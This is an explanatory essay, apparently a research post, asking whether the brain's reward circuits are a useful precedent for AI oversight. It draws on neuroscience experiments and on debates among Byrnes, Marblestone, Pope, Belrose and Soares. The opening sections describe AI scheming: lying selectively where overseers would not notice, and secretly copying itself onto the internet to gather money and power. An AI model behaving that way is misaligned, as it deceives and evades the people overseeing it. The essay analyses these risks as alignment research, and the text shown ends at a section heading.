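Suppose an AI has 100 chances to lie, and overseers would notice 90 of the lies. Each unnoticed lie earns it 1 point, and each noticed lie loses it 10. An AI that always lies gains 10 points and loses 900, for a total of −890. An AI that never lies scores 0. But an AI that can identify the 10 lies overseers would miss, and tells only those, scores +10, so training favours it over the honest one.

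The argument that the AI in this example will learn to lie selectively depends on four conditions. The AI must be able to tell which lies will escape notice. Otherwise each lie lowers its score by 8.9 points on average, and honesty is its best policy. Unnoticed lies must also earn it extra points, or honesty and selective lying score the same. The AI must discover that selective lying scores higher, either by getting away with it during training or by working it out in advance. Finally, training must be powerful enough to teach it such a conditional rule. Byrnes considers this last condition easy to meet, since existing game-playing systems already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

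Developers can try to make the cases harder to tell apart by setting traps, in which an AI seems able to misbehave without being caught. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the AI wants. He imagines a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will walk out, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to be free. The example is convincing evidence that punishment can leave an existing desire in place, but weaker evidence that it would create a desire to deceive in an AI that didn't already have one.

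A high score also doesn't show what motivates an AI. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several predictions about what will drive powerful AIs, including a desire for reward for its own sake, a collection of habits suited to particular situations, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these could produce behaviour that training rewards. An AI that lies selectively might therefore have a general wish to avoid detection, or only a habit of leaving out doubtful results when a certain kind of rater is reading. Byrnes's argument requires something closer to the general wish. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there, because a powerful copy outside the lab would help with almost any goal. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most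 effective strategy.

The other uncertainty is whether overseers can improve along with the AI. A reader of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested a chain of AI overseers like the one Belrose and Pope describe, starting with an honest human. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid objection to what he had first written, though he doubts the plan for other reasons. He now accepts that AI assistants might stop a system of similar ability from drifting too far into deception. He still distinguishes preventing an act from preventing the desire to do it. Adults can easily stop a small child from climbing Everest, but to stop him from wanting to, they would have to follow him everywhere and keep him off every hill and climbing frame.

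Byrnes's argument is most convincing for an AI that can plan ahead and gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning. He says that today's language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and that training on human ratings changes them only modestly. He is more worried about heavy training on tasks with answers a computer can check, which he thinks could wear away the good behaviour that models pick up from human text. Models trained this way have lied and cheated, but he does not count their obvious lies as evidence of scheming, because developers can see them and train them away. In *Self-dialogue*, a version five times as long from earlier in 2025, he writes that he had "long felt confused" about whether such rewards would make a brain-like AI scheme.

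### Approval as an innate reward

Parents can punish only the lies they discover, but many people are honest even when nobody could find out. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes this honesty to an innate drive he calls *Approval Reward*. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A man talking to a woman called Zoe feels good if she seems pleased with him and bad if she seems displeased. The reward then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. He can feel proud of an honest act that nobody saw, because the reward responds to his own thoughts about the act.

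Byrnes believes this happens to most people thousands of times a day and makes long plans bearable. Someone saving for a car has to do without other things for three months, but she can feel proud of her plan today. The same process would also explain why people want to be a certain kind of person, since they reward themselves for having desires that their friends and heroes would admire.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. He says the robot would learn to want her to notice it following rules, but would take no pride in following them. If he is right, human honesty is poor evidence that rewarding good behaviour produces good motives, because people's reward does not depend only on their behaviour.

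Byrnes's explanation has gaps, and he acknowledges several of them. One reader asked whether the argument about lies would also apply to any imperfect reward with access to the learner's thoughts, since the learner could come to think in ways the reward misses. Byrnes agreed that it applies to at least some such rewards, and he has not yet explained in detail why human social drives escape it. Access to thoughts is not enough by itself, since a curiosity reward has it too and he believes that reward makes an AI harder to align. Another reader reported that he began to feel proud of selfish acts after he replaced the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character of his own choosing. This is one man's account of his own mind, but a more capable AI might easily manage the same kind of tampering.

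Byrnes has raised a similar doubt about his own honesty. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI with overwhelming power might find getting caught absurd, and then nothing would stop it from lying. But he decided that this was not his main reason for being honest, because he minds being caught in a lie that would bother nobody but hardly minds annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. He concluded that motives based on pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the rewards correctly.

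### Borrowing designs from the brain

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone also thinks the brain is most useful as a source of reward designs. In his Asterisk essay, he writes that AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn from errors, but have barely explored which signals should drive the learning. Survival and reproduction give feedback too late to guide an animal's learning, so the brain rewards intermediate things such as warmth, play and exploration.

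Marblestone's best example of such a design is a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012. The simulated infant begins with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so the infant can use these events as labelled examples to learn to recognise hands. The infant also has an innate face detector, which draws its attention to people's eyes. It can learn to work out where someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. Real infants use that ability to attend to the same things as their caretakers, which helps them imitate and understand other people. The model shows how a few crude signals in the right order can teach something that none of them could detect, though it does not prove that infants learn this way.

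Reward design can also include the timing of a signal. When a songbird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses the dopamine signals that correct its song during practice, so the bird performs the song it has learned without changing it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that maternal instinct makes him more hopeful about AI, because it lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable mother. The baby's apparent oversight depends on the circuits that make the mother care, and without them its cries would have little effect on her. Marblestone asks which circuits these are, and suggests comparing related species with different social instincts to find out how their steering subsystems differ. Developers would have to build something equivalent to those circuits into an AI before they could rely on its concern for people.

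In 2026 Byrnes tried to work out what that might involve. He would combine Approval Reward with a drive for sympathy, which makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. Sympathy alone worries him, because an AI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward could counter this by making the AI proud of respecting what people want. He would leave out spite, and he doesn't want to copy all human instincts, since they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking. The same drives might also have different effects in a machine that never had a human body or childhood.

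The engineering problems are considerable. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its reward code could detect, and it would have to use them when thinking about people. The drives would also need suitable limits. If they were too narrow, the AI might ignore some people's suffering, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A reward for approval could also teach the AI to seem honest rather than be honest. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn, because the other person's reaction depends directly on how honest the AI seems. He would therefore try to base honesty on an innate dislike of confusion, hoping that the AI would come to take pride in understanding things and sharing what it found. He expects this plan to fail, although it is his favourite so far.

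Both men limit their claims for the approach. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an AI far more intelligent than people. He also says that Byrnes's model may have little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. Byrnes thinks they won't be enough. He grants that language models already show some signs of wanting approval, which he attributes to their imitation of human text, but he takes no position on whether these signs would last as the models became more capable.

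### Whether the steering works at all

In an early discussion of Byrnes's ideas, a reader raised a more basic objection, which applies to both the middle view and the brain precedent. The reader asked why anyone should assume that the subcortex succeeds in steering the cortex. Some people give up sex or devote themselves to moral theories such as utilitarianism, and a simple reading of their innate rewards would not predict either choice. If the steering fails in unfamiliar circumstances, engineers have little reason to copy it.

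Byrnes called this a fair point and gave two answers. His cautious answer was that the brain's methods are worth understanding however well they work, because engineers could start from them and improve on them. His bolder answer was that copying the relevant parts might produce an AI that cares about people as much as people care about each other, and for the same reasons, and that developers could adjust it to be less jealous and more careful than a typical human. He then raised doubts, including whether the drives need a human body to work properly and whether a kind person would stay kind if someone kept raising her intelligence.

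His later work suggests another reply, that a monk's celibacy could come from wanting the approval of his order or of God. One innate drive would then have outweighed another, and the steering would not have failed. But almost any behaviour could be credited to some drive, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure of steering. The objection matters more for the brain precedent, which needs reliable steering, than for the search for designs, which needs only some drives worth copying.

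Whether the brain can also reassure people about overseeing AI depends on four points of dispute:

- Whether the reward circuits steer the cortex well only because evolution shaped the two together.
- Whether the steering depends on rewards that begin at birth and continue for life.
- Whether a simple overseer can still steer a learner that thinks much faster than it does and can exploit its mistakes.
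- Whether the brain's steering counts as a success when people have fewer children than they could, or only when one judges it by what the innate drives reward.

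## Whether it matters that evolution built the overseer and the learner together

The same genome specifies a person's reward circuits, the learning rules of the cortex and the main connections between the two. Natural selection also acted on them together. An animal would usually have left few descendants if its cortex ignored sensible drives, or if it had harmful drives, such as a liking for poison, even with a capable cortex. People have no such shared history with the AI they oversee. If reward circuits can steer the cortex only because the two evolved together, the brain is weak evidence that an overseer without that shared history could steer a stronger learner.

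The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, describes this history as an inner loop of learning within a single lifetime, nested in an outer loop of evolution. He treats evolution as a slow kind of reinforcement learning with the number of offspring as its reward. Evolution has run for hundreds of millions of years and, by his estimate, has tried out countless quadrillions of individuals.

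### What fits in a genome

Evolution could not store its results as a complete wiring diagram, because the genome is too small. Zador shows this with a rough calculation. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or a little under 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and, at 1,000 connections each, about 100 trillion connections. Picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need:

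10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing but the brain. Zador rounds the gap to a factor of a million. Very small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

A mammal's genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain. A short rule can produce a huge number of connections. For example, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador suspects that the small genome is partly an advantage, because it favours general rules that work in many situations. Evolution could have given humans a larger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large as ours.

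The distribution of neuron types suggests where evolution used its freedom to shape the brain. The mouse atlases that Chen and Macosko review place most of the variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected to find most of it in the cortex, where one estimate put the number of cell types as high as 1,000.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference with two power laws, in which the number of cell types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. If the exponents were 0.1 and 1.2, a learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.3 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many would have about 16 times as many. On their account, each innate behaviour needs its own hardware. For swallowing, for instance, a brainstem circuit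 must activate dozens of muscles in order while tracking breathing, so that food does not enter the airway.

If they are right, evolution specified the overseer in detail and the learner mostly as a repeated pattern. This fits the idea that evolution built the two together, but it doesn't show how closely they depend on each other, because a list of cell types doesn't record which cells connect to which.

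### Connections and timing

A shared genome can supply connections that are in place before learning begins, which Zador calls a scaffold. For example, when young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, forming a map of the space. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but the rat has to learn a new map in each new environment.

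Zador believes that faces work in a similar way. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and humans have an area of cortex that responds selectively to faces. Zador disagrees with Byrnes here, since he thinks that animal brains are not blank slates and that most animal behaviour is innate. If the genome determines roughly where in the cortex an animal will learn about faces, it can also connect that area to the circuits for social feelings. However, an innate face detector outside the cortex, like the one Byrnes places in the superior colliculus, could also produce the monkeys' early preference.

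Because evolution built the overseer and the learner together, the overseer can also change its demands as the learner matures, on a schedule that selection has adjusted. Crowing is normally part of a cockerel's adult sexual behaviour, but chicks of either sex will crow within a day or two if an experimenter gives them testosterone shortly after hatching. The crowing circuit is nearly ready long before the bird has any use for it, and testosterone switches it on. Chen and Macosko add that puberty and body fat change the strength of mammals' innate drives. AI developers can also change a reward during training, but they have to work out the schedule themselves.

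### How an innate circuit finds a learned idea

Joint design is least able to supply a link between an innate circuit and an idea that does not exist yet. When a child learns to fear wasps, for example, which neurons in her cortex come to represent wasps depends on random details of her early wiring and on what she happens to see. As with the mouse and the dark shape overhead, the genome cannot connect those neurons to an innate circuit in advance.

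The genome can set up a search, which the Thought Assessors carry out in Byrnes's model. The genome specifies a broad bundle of connections from a region of cortex to a cell that influences fear. When an independent signal arrives, in this case the pain of a sting, a learning rule keeps the connections from neurons that were active just before the signal and removes the rest.

Suppose the bundle comes from 1,000 neurons, ten of which respond whenever the child sees a wasp. Each of the other 990 has a one in ten chance of being active at any moment. After the first sting, the rule keeps the ten wasp neurons and about 99 others that were active by coincidence. About ten of the others remain after the second sting and about one after the third, though real neurons change more gradually. The cell now responds almost entirely to wasps, and the genome never had to specify where the wasp neurons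 were.

The search can go wrong if two things always occur together. If every wasp the child meets appears at a picnic, the connections from her picnic neurons will survive too, and she may come to fear picnics. The genome can reduce such mistakes through the sources it sets for the bundle, the innate signals and the speed of learning. These could vary over evolution, and natural selection could keep the combinations that worked.

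An innate circuit can also influence which ideas the learner forms. *Brain switching* (Balaban, 2005) describes experiments in which Peter Marler raised song sparrows and swamp sparrows from the egg and let them hear both species' songs equally often. Each species tended to learn its own song, and an inability to produce the other's was unlikely to be the reason. Marler proposed that a crude innate template directs a young bird's attention to roughly the right sounds, which the bird then memorises in detail. Balaban suggests that human speech might work similarly. Other animals can learn to distinguish speech sounds for a food reward, seemingly much as people do, but they show no spontaneous interest in them. Human infants may differ mainly in paying attention to speech.

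AI developers have a clear advantage over the genome because they can wait until the learner has formed its ideas. With enough labelled examples, they can search a trained network for activity that goes with a particular idea. The small component that turns a language model into a reward model already does something like this. But developers still need an equivalent of the sting, such as code they know to be unsafe, and they may not have any for programs that no rater can check.

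### Quail cells in a chick's brain

If an overseer has to evolve with its learner, an overseer from another species should work badly. Long, Kennedy and Balaban (2001), in *Transferring an inborn auditory perceptual predisposition with interspecies brain transplants*, tried something close to this with Japanese quail and domestic chickens. When danger is near, parents of both species give a call that their young run towards, but the two calls sound different. Balaban's laboratory hatched chicks and quail that had never heard an adult, then played both calls to them equally. Most favoured the call of their own species, some had no preference, and none reliably favoured the other call.

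The experimenters replaced parts of the brain in chick embryos with the matching tissue from quail embryos, surveying the brain from front to back. Replacing one region changed which calls the chicks preferred. This region lies at the front of the midbrain and extends into the neighbouring diencephalon, which includes the hypothalamus and thalamus. Every chick with quail tissue there approached quail calls. The change in preference did not depend on any change in the sounds the chicks made, so they were probably not just following sounds that resembled their own voices.

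Earlier transplants had given chickens parts of the quail's crow. Quail bob their heads up and down as they crow, while chickens hold theirs still. Chickens with quail tissue in the back part of the brainstem crowed with a chicken's voice but bobbed their heads like quail, in time with the sound. They moved their heads normally when they ate, drank or yawned. Transplants between two chickens changed nothing, so the surgery was not the cause. The quail cells had joined the chicken's circuits well enough to respond to its signals at the right moments.

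These results count against the strongest version of the objection, in which an overseer works only with the exact learner it evolved with, but they do not show that an outside overseer would work. Quail and chickens are close relatives that presumably inherited most of their rules for connecting brain regions from a common ancestor. The surgeons also operated before the cells had joined any circuit, so the two parts developed together, although they had not evolved together. The chicks with quail tissue favoured quail calls more strongly than ordinary quail do. Balaban thinks this may be because the two species mature at different speeds, in which case even this small mismatch affected the result.

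The test also measured a simple reaction within days of hatching. A chick might run towards a call without relying much on its learning subsystem, so the experiment doesn't show that quail drives can shape what a chicken comes to want over its life.

Swaps between more distant species are harder to interpret. Balaban describes informal reports by Paul Pietsch, who put the brains of frog tadpoles into 12 salamander larvae. Eight never regained consciousness. The other four could stand, swim and inspect a worm, but they never ate one, or apparently anything else, and Pietsch had to force-feed them. The brains may have had no drive to eat worms, since tadpoles eat algae, or they may never have connected properly to their new bodies. When Pietsch transplanted only the cerebral hemispheres, which contain much of the learning subsystem, the salamanders fed normally, as expected if feeding depends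 on the host's older circuits. However, Pietsch did not disclose how many animals he tested.

In the most relevant experiment, Chen, Balaban and Jarvis (2012) gave quail embryos the telencephalon of a zebra finch (*Interspecies Avian Brain Chimeras Reveal That Large Brain Size Differences Are Influenced*). Finches learn their songs and quail do not, so this combined a more capable vocal learner with the rest of a quail's brain. The tissues fused well and the major pathways connected, but the experimenters examined the embryos before they hatched, so they could not see how the animals would behave. Nobody knows whether the quail's drives would have steered the finch tissue, or towards what.

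### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Another set of experiments left the overseer alone and changed what the learner received. Experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory thalamus, a relay that normally passes on sound. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that the auditory cortex then came to respond to sights much as the visual cortex does. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that the auditory cortex also developed groups of cells that prefer lines at the same angle, a basic feature of the visual cortex.

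Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether the ferrets could use this information. The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), explains the method. The experimenters rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, but would have gone right if the light had seemed like a sound.

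How much the cortex had changed is less clear. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) accepts that the ferrets used the rewired cortex to respond to the light, because they could no longer respond once the experimenters had destroyed that cortex. But detecting a light is a simple task that does not require the detailed visual processing that Sharma and colleagues looked for. An auditory cortex that detects signals of any kind could have done this.

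Even on that cautious reading, the rest of the brain used visual information that arrived from an unusual place. This supports the idea that the brain can learn to find useful signals without each one having a fixed location. Innate reactions may be less flexible. Later work in Sur's laboratory found that sending visual input through the auditory pathway changed how animals learned to fear a visual cue. The ferrets also kept their own reward circuits and most of their original connections, so the experiment tested how the brain handles an unfamiliar input, not an unfamiliar overseer.

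The experiments on birds and ferrets suggest that the brain tolerates a good deal of rearrangement as long as the general building plan stays the same. They cannot show whether an overseer could work without that shared plan, which is the question that matters most for AI.

### Access without understanding

AI developers might reply that they, like evolution, build both the learner and its reward. They choose the network's design and learning rule, write or train the reward, and can change every weight. On this view, they have far better access to the learner than evolution did.

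Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, was not convinced by Belrose and Pope. In his response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he wrote that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He agreed that access to the weights is a reason for hope, and that researchers could probably work out in time what networks are doing. But he expected them to learn from this how to make AI more capable before they learned how to make it safe.

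Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was about changing a network, not reading it. He said it holds even if the person making the changes doesn't know how the network works. He also objected to drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution, because the two processes differ in ways that explain their different results.

Pope is right that a designer can succeed without understanding, and evolution is the best example, since it produced the reward circuits and the cortex without understanding either. But evolution had an enormous number of trials, in each of which an animal lived with its drives and suffered the consequences. Developers who lack understanding need a similar substitute for it. Gradient descent tests very efficiently whether a change improves the score, but it does not test whether the score is the right one. Evolution did test this, by eliminating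 animals with bad drives.

Developers could try to copy this outer loop. Byrnes expects the makers of a brain-like AI to write most of its code by hand, but thinks they may use automated searches to choose settings such as learning rates and the relative strengths of the AI's drives. A search would train many AIs with different settings and keep the best. This would be a form of joint design, since it would select the learner and the reward as a pair. Each trial would be a complete training run, so the search would be expensive. Byrnes notes that the largest language models already cost too much for ordinary searches like this.

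Developers would also have to decide which of the AIs had turned out best. Evolution required no such judgement, because animals with better-matched parts left more descendants. A developer comparing 1,000 trained AIs would have to tell the honest ones from those that only seem honest, which is the oversight problem the search was meant to solve. The search could still help with faults that people can recognise, such as an AI neglecting one of its drives. To avoid the faults they can't recognise, developers would need to know in advance which reward produces good motives, and Byrnes calls that an unsolved problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

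### Six million years and a few months

Evolution also had time to adjust the overseer as the learner grew. Chen and Macosko report that the cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees over about 6 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is around 240,000 generations. AI companies now release new models every few months. The reader who asked Byrnes how a small critic could train a large actor suggested that evolution may have fixed the problems slowly as the cortex expanded, or may not have fixed them all yet.

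According to Chen and Macosko, the cortex expanded because the cells that produce its neurons multiplied more, which made more copies of an existing design. They compare this with adding parameters to an artificial network. If growth of this kind leaves the relationship between reward and learner mostly unchanged, a larger version of an existing AI might need little new oversight. The case for this is weaker when developers also change how a model works or learns. Soares expects a better understanding of networks to lead to such changes, because it will reveal where current designs are wasteful.

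Developers can also revise the overseer much faster than evolution can. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The two schedules used to match, but as the climate has warmed, the plants' growing season has shifted and the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. Developers who noticed a similar mistake in a reward could correct it before the next training run, while the caribou have to wait for evolution.

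## Whether it matters that reward acts from birth and never stops

Innate drives act from an animal's birth, when its cortex can do very little, until its death. A language model is trained on ratings only after pretraining, after which developers usually release it with fixed weights. The model can still use what someone tells it, but only while the words remain in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once.

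If the reward system steers the cortex well only because it starts early and never stops, its success is weak evidence about what an overseer who starts late and stops early can do. This objection often combines three claims: that early reward shapes which concepts the learner forms, that constant reward corrects the learner when its aims drift, and that the reward grows along with the learner's abilities. The evidence differs for each claim, and a language model might need some of these features of reward but not others.

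### A drive that arrives ten years late

If reward must be present while concepts form, a drive that starts late should have trouble influencing a learner that already has its concepts. Puberty is a natural test of this, because it adds a strong drive to a child who has been learning for about ten years. Beren Millidge, in *Human sexuality as test case for alignment* (2022), considers it one of evolution's most impressive successes. The genome has no control over what a child sees and learns in those years, yet almost everyone ends up wanting sex.

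People usually want sex before they have had it, and sometimes before they understand what it is. If ordinary reinforcement produced the desire, a person would first happen to have sex, find it rewarding and then want more. Millidge also thinks the drive itself must be simple. Hormones bring about many of the changes of puberty, and they spread too widely through the brain to adjust particular connections. Finding a partner takes much more complicated skills, which people have to learn from experience. In *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, the version of the essay he posted for discussion, he told a reader that the case proves a robust drive can enter an experienced learner through a very narrow channel.

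This supports the brain precedent, because AI developers are in a similar position when they begin to rate a model that has already finished pretraining. Millidge describes a sudden "on switch" around puberty, but some of the details are less tidy. In *The Magical Age of 10* (2000), Herdt and McClintock examine a different account, in which stable sexual attraction develops by about the age of 10, after the adrenal glands mature but before the ovaries or testes do. One of Millidge's readers knew people who reported a sex drive at five. Another pointed out that children come across love and desire in stories long before they feel them, so the relevant concepts may already be in place when the drive arrives. Millidge agreed that culture shapes how innate reactions spread to new things.

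Millidge roughly estimates that evolution's success rate is above 95%, counting homosexuality, asexuality and unusual sexual interests as failures. Readers disputed this count because sex also strengthens social bonds and childless relatives can help raise a family's children. Millidge replied that he had deliberately assumed the worst case for evolution.

Experiments on hamsters show in more detail how a reward can appear late. Bell and Sisk (2013), in *Dopamine Mediates Testosterone-Induced Social Reward in Male Syrian Hamsters*, used a scent that female hamsters produce. In the standard test, experimenters expose an animal to the scent in one place and later check whether it prefers to spend time there. Adult males that had never mated preferred that place, but juvenile males did not. According to *Neural and endocrine mechanisms underlying adolescent maturation*, a summary of this research,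 testosterone made the scent rewarding to juveniles too, and the effect depended on dopamine. The scent also activated the reward system in adults but not in juveniles.

So a hormone can make something rewarding that had no appeal before, even without any sexual experience. But an innate circuit can detect a scent on its own, whereas none can recognise the particular classmate a teenager comes to desire. Nobody has traced how desire attaches to a particular person.

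Puberty also adds a drive to a learner already shaped by reward, since hunger, pain, affection and the wish for approval have been acting on the child from birth, whereas ratings are the first reward a pretrained model receives. The human brain also develops according to a plan that includes puberty, much as a chick has a nearly complete circuit for crowing months before it needs it.

Mice that cannot make dopamine are a closer match, because they lack one of the main reward signals from the start. Zhou and Palmiter created them by disabling a gene that cells need to make dopamine, then restoring it only in cells that make a related chemical, noradrenaline. As they reported in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), the dopamine neurons and their connections looked normal, and so did most features of the neurons they connect to in the striatum. A few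 weeks after birth the mice became inactive and stopped feeding. Within minutes of being injected with L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, they moved around more than ordinary mice and ate more.

The circuits for feeding and movement had therefore developed without dopamine. This is limited evidence against the idea that the signal must be present while the learner develops, because much of what a young mouse needs to eat is innate, and dopamine is not the only signal the steering subsystem sends. The experiment does not show that a mouse would form the same concepts without dopamine.

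A language model may get some of the benefit of early reward indirectly, because it learns from text written by people whose concepts reward had been shaping since birth. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes stresses that a pretrained model produces whatever text it expects to come next, so it copies human behaviour without wanting to. A person copies someone else because she wants to, and her wants come from past rewards. He argues that expecting and wanting are separate in the brain from the start, whereas a language model has no obvious line between them. Belrose replied that she could not see why any of this was relevant to safety. She also doubted that the brain separates beliefs and desires so neatly, because people mix them up all the time.

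Her doubt about the brain is reasonable, but the difference could still matter. If a model's good behaviour is mostly copied, ratings only have to bring out one kind of human behaviour over others, which is a smaller task than the reward system's. Success with language models would then owe much more to the training text than to the overseer. The same complication affects weak-to-strong training, which relies on what the strong model learned in pretraining.

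### When the signal changes in an adult

If decades of reward had finished shaping people's desires by middle age, changing the signal after that should make little difference to what they want. Doctors regularly change it when they treat Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die. Some patients take levodopa (L-DOPA), some take *dopamine agonists*, which act directly on the brain's dopamine receptors, and many take both. Some patients on these drugs develop *impulse control disorders*, such as gambling or shopping that they cannot stop even when it ruins them.

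*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues, 2010) measured how common this is among 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected the patients at random from clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. The interviewers did not know which drugs each patient took. According to a later review, *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease*, 17.1% of the patients on dopamine agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 6.9% of the others. Among patients who took levodopa alone, the figure was 7.2%.

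The medical news site MDedge reported rates for each disorder when Weintraub's group first presented the study at a conference. Compulsive gambling affected 3.5% of patients on agonists and 1.6% of patients not taking them, and compulsive buying affected 7.2% and 2.9%. The odds of each disorder were two to three times higher for patients on the drugs.

The study looked at each patient only once, so it cannot prove that the drugs were responsible. Patients who get agonists may differ from those who don't. A drug manufacturer supported the study, though a company that sells these drugs would be unlikely to want this result. A later study in France followed 411 people diagnosed within the past five years for about three years on average, according to the American Academy of Neurology. About 87% had taken an agonist at some point, and 20% already had an impulse control disorder when the study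 began.

Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*, found that almost half the patients had had impulse control disorders after five years. Higher agonist doses and longer treatment were both linked to more disorders, while levodopa showed no such link. Patients who cut their agonist dose, even by more than half, still had a high rate. Among those who stopped taking agonists, the rate was no longer significantly higher than among people who had never taken them, which makes it more likely that the drugs were the cause.

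How they do it is less clear. The review suggests that extra dopamine activity may make people more willing to take risks. Another possibility, based on the reward prediction error, is that an agonist hides part of the drop in dopamine that should follow a loss, because it stays on the receptors whether a gambler wins or loses. We cannot tell from the surveys whether the drugs change what a gambler wants at the moment, as in the first explanation, or what she learns, as in the second.

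On either explanation, decades of normal reward had not locked these people's aims in place. The brain's steering seems to need a working signal in adulthood. But the patients are weaker evidence that a normal signal corrects drift. Their drugs pulled them off course by adding something to the signal, which doesn't show that the same would have happened if the signal had stopped. Most patients on agonists also had none of the four disorders.

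If a language model's weights are fixed at release, a faulty reward cannot change it afterward. This avoids one version of the problem, but it also means that a good reward cannot repair the model.

### When the signal disappears

Mice without dopamine look like the missing experiment, in which the signal stops and behaviour breaks down. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (Hnasko, Szczypka and colleagues, 2004) reports that the mice grow normally for a week but, if untreated, starve to death by three to four weeks of age. A daily injection of L-DOPA keeps them alive, and the effect of each dose lasts eight to ten hours.

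These mice seem to have kept the aim of eating but lost the ability to act on it. They ate within minutes of an injection, whereas a mouse that had lost the aim would need time to acquire it again. Their quick recovery counts against the idea that aims collapse without constant reward.

A maze experiment by Robinson and colleagues supports this reading. According to the review *Dopamine in the Brain*, they gave dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which made them active enough to run through a T-shaped maze with food in it. Without dopamine, the mice did not show in their behaviour what they had learned. When the experimenters restored dopamine with L-DOPA on a later day, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or learn about it.

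Even the loss of seeking may be less complete than it first appeared. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that 72 hours after their last dose, these mice still started eating about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long eating. They ate less overall, however, and because they had difficulty with hard pellets, the experimenters gave them a gel. Some of the starvation may therefore come from trouble eating rather than from a loss of seeking.

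Even a partial signal can be useful. Hnasko and colleagues used a virus to restore dopamine production in only one part of the striatum. The treated mice fed themselves for months without injections, though they stayed about a third lighter than their littermates, and after an 18-hour fast they ate as fast as ordinary mice. But when the experimenters injected insulin, which lowers blood sugar, ordinary mice ate more and the treated mice did not, so the treatment had restored everyday feeding but not this emergency response. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, raising dopamine in the striatum to 10% of its normal level is enough for normal feeding and survival.

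The mice are therefore a poor model of an AI whose training has ended. In an animal, dopamine helps both to teach behaviour and to produce it, so removing it stops the behaviour before anyone can see whether the animal's aims would have drifted. But a language model still acts as readily as before when it stops receiving reward after release.

Researchers have also tested whether experience can make a signal unnecessary. Female mice can learn to seek out things they associate with a male's scent. The review *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals* describes a study in which females that had never mated could not learn this after surgeons removed their ovaries, which produce sex hormones. Females with sexual experience learned it even without ovaries. The hormones seem to matter most at the beginning, and after that experience can replace them. If AI training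 is similar, a limited period of ratings could have lasting effects.

How long a language model's trained aims last depends on whether anyone trains it again. Fixed weights do not drift, so a model that nobody retrains does not need constant reward to keep its aims, though it can still behave badly in situations that its training did not cover. But developers and customers can train a released model further for a new purpose, and this may weaken what the ratings taught it, even if nobody intends that. A person's drives still respond when she takes up a new job, whereas the people who rated the model usually play no part in its later training unless the developers bring them back.

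### Whether the reward grows with the learner

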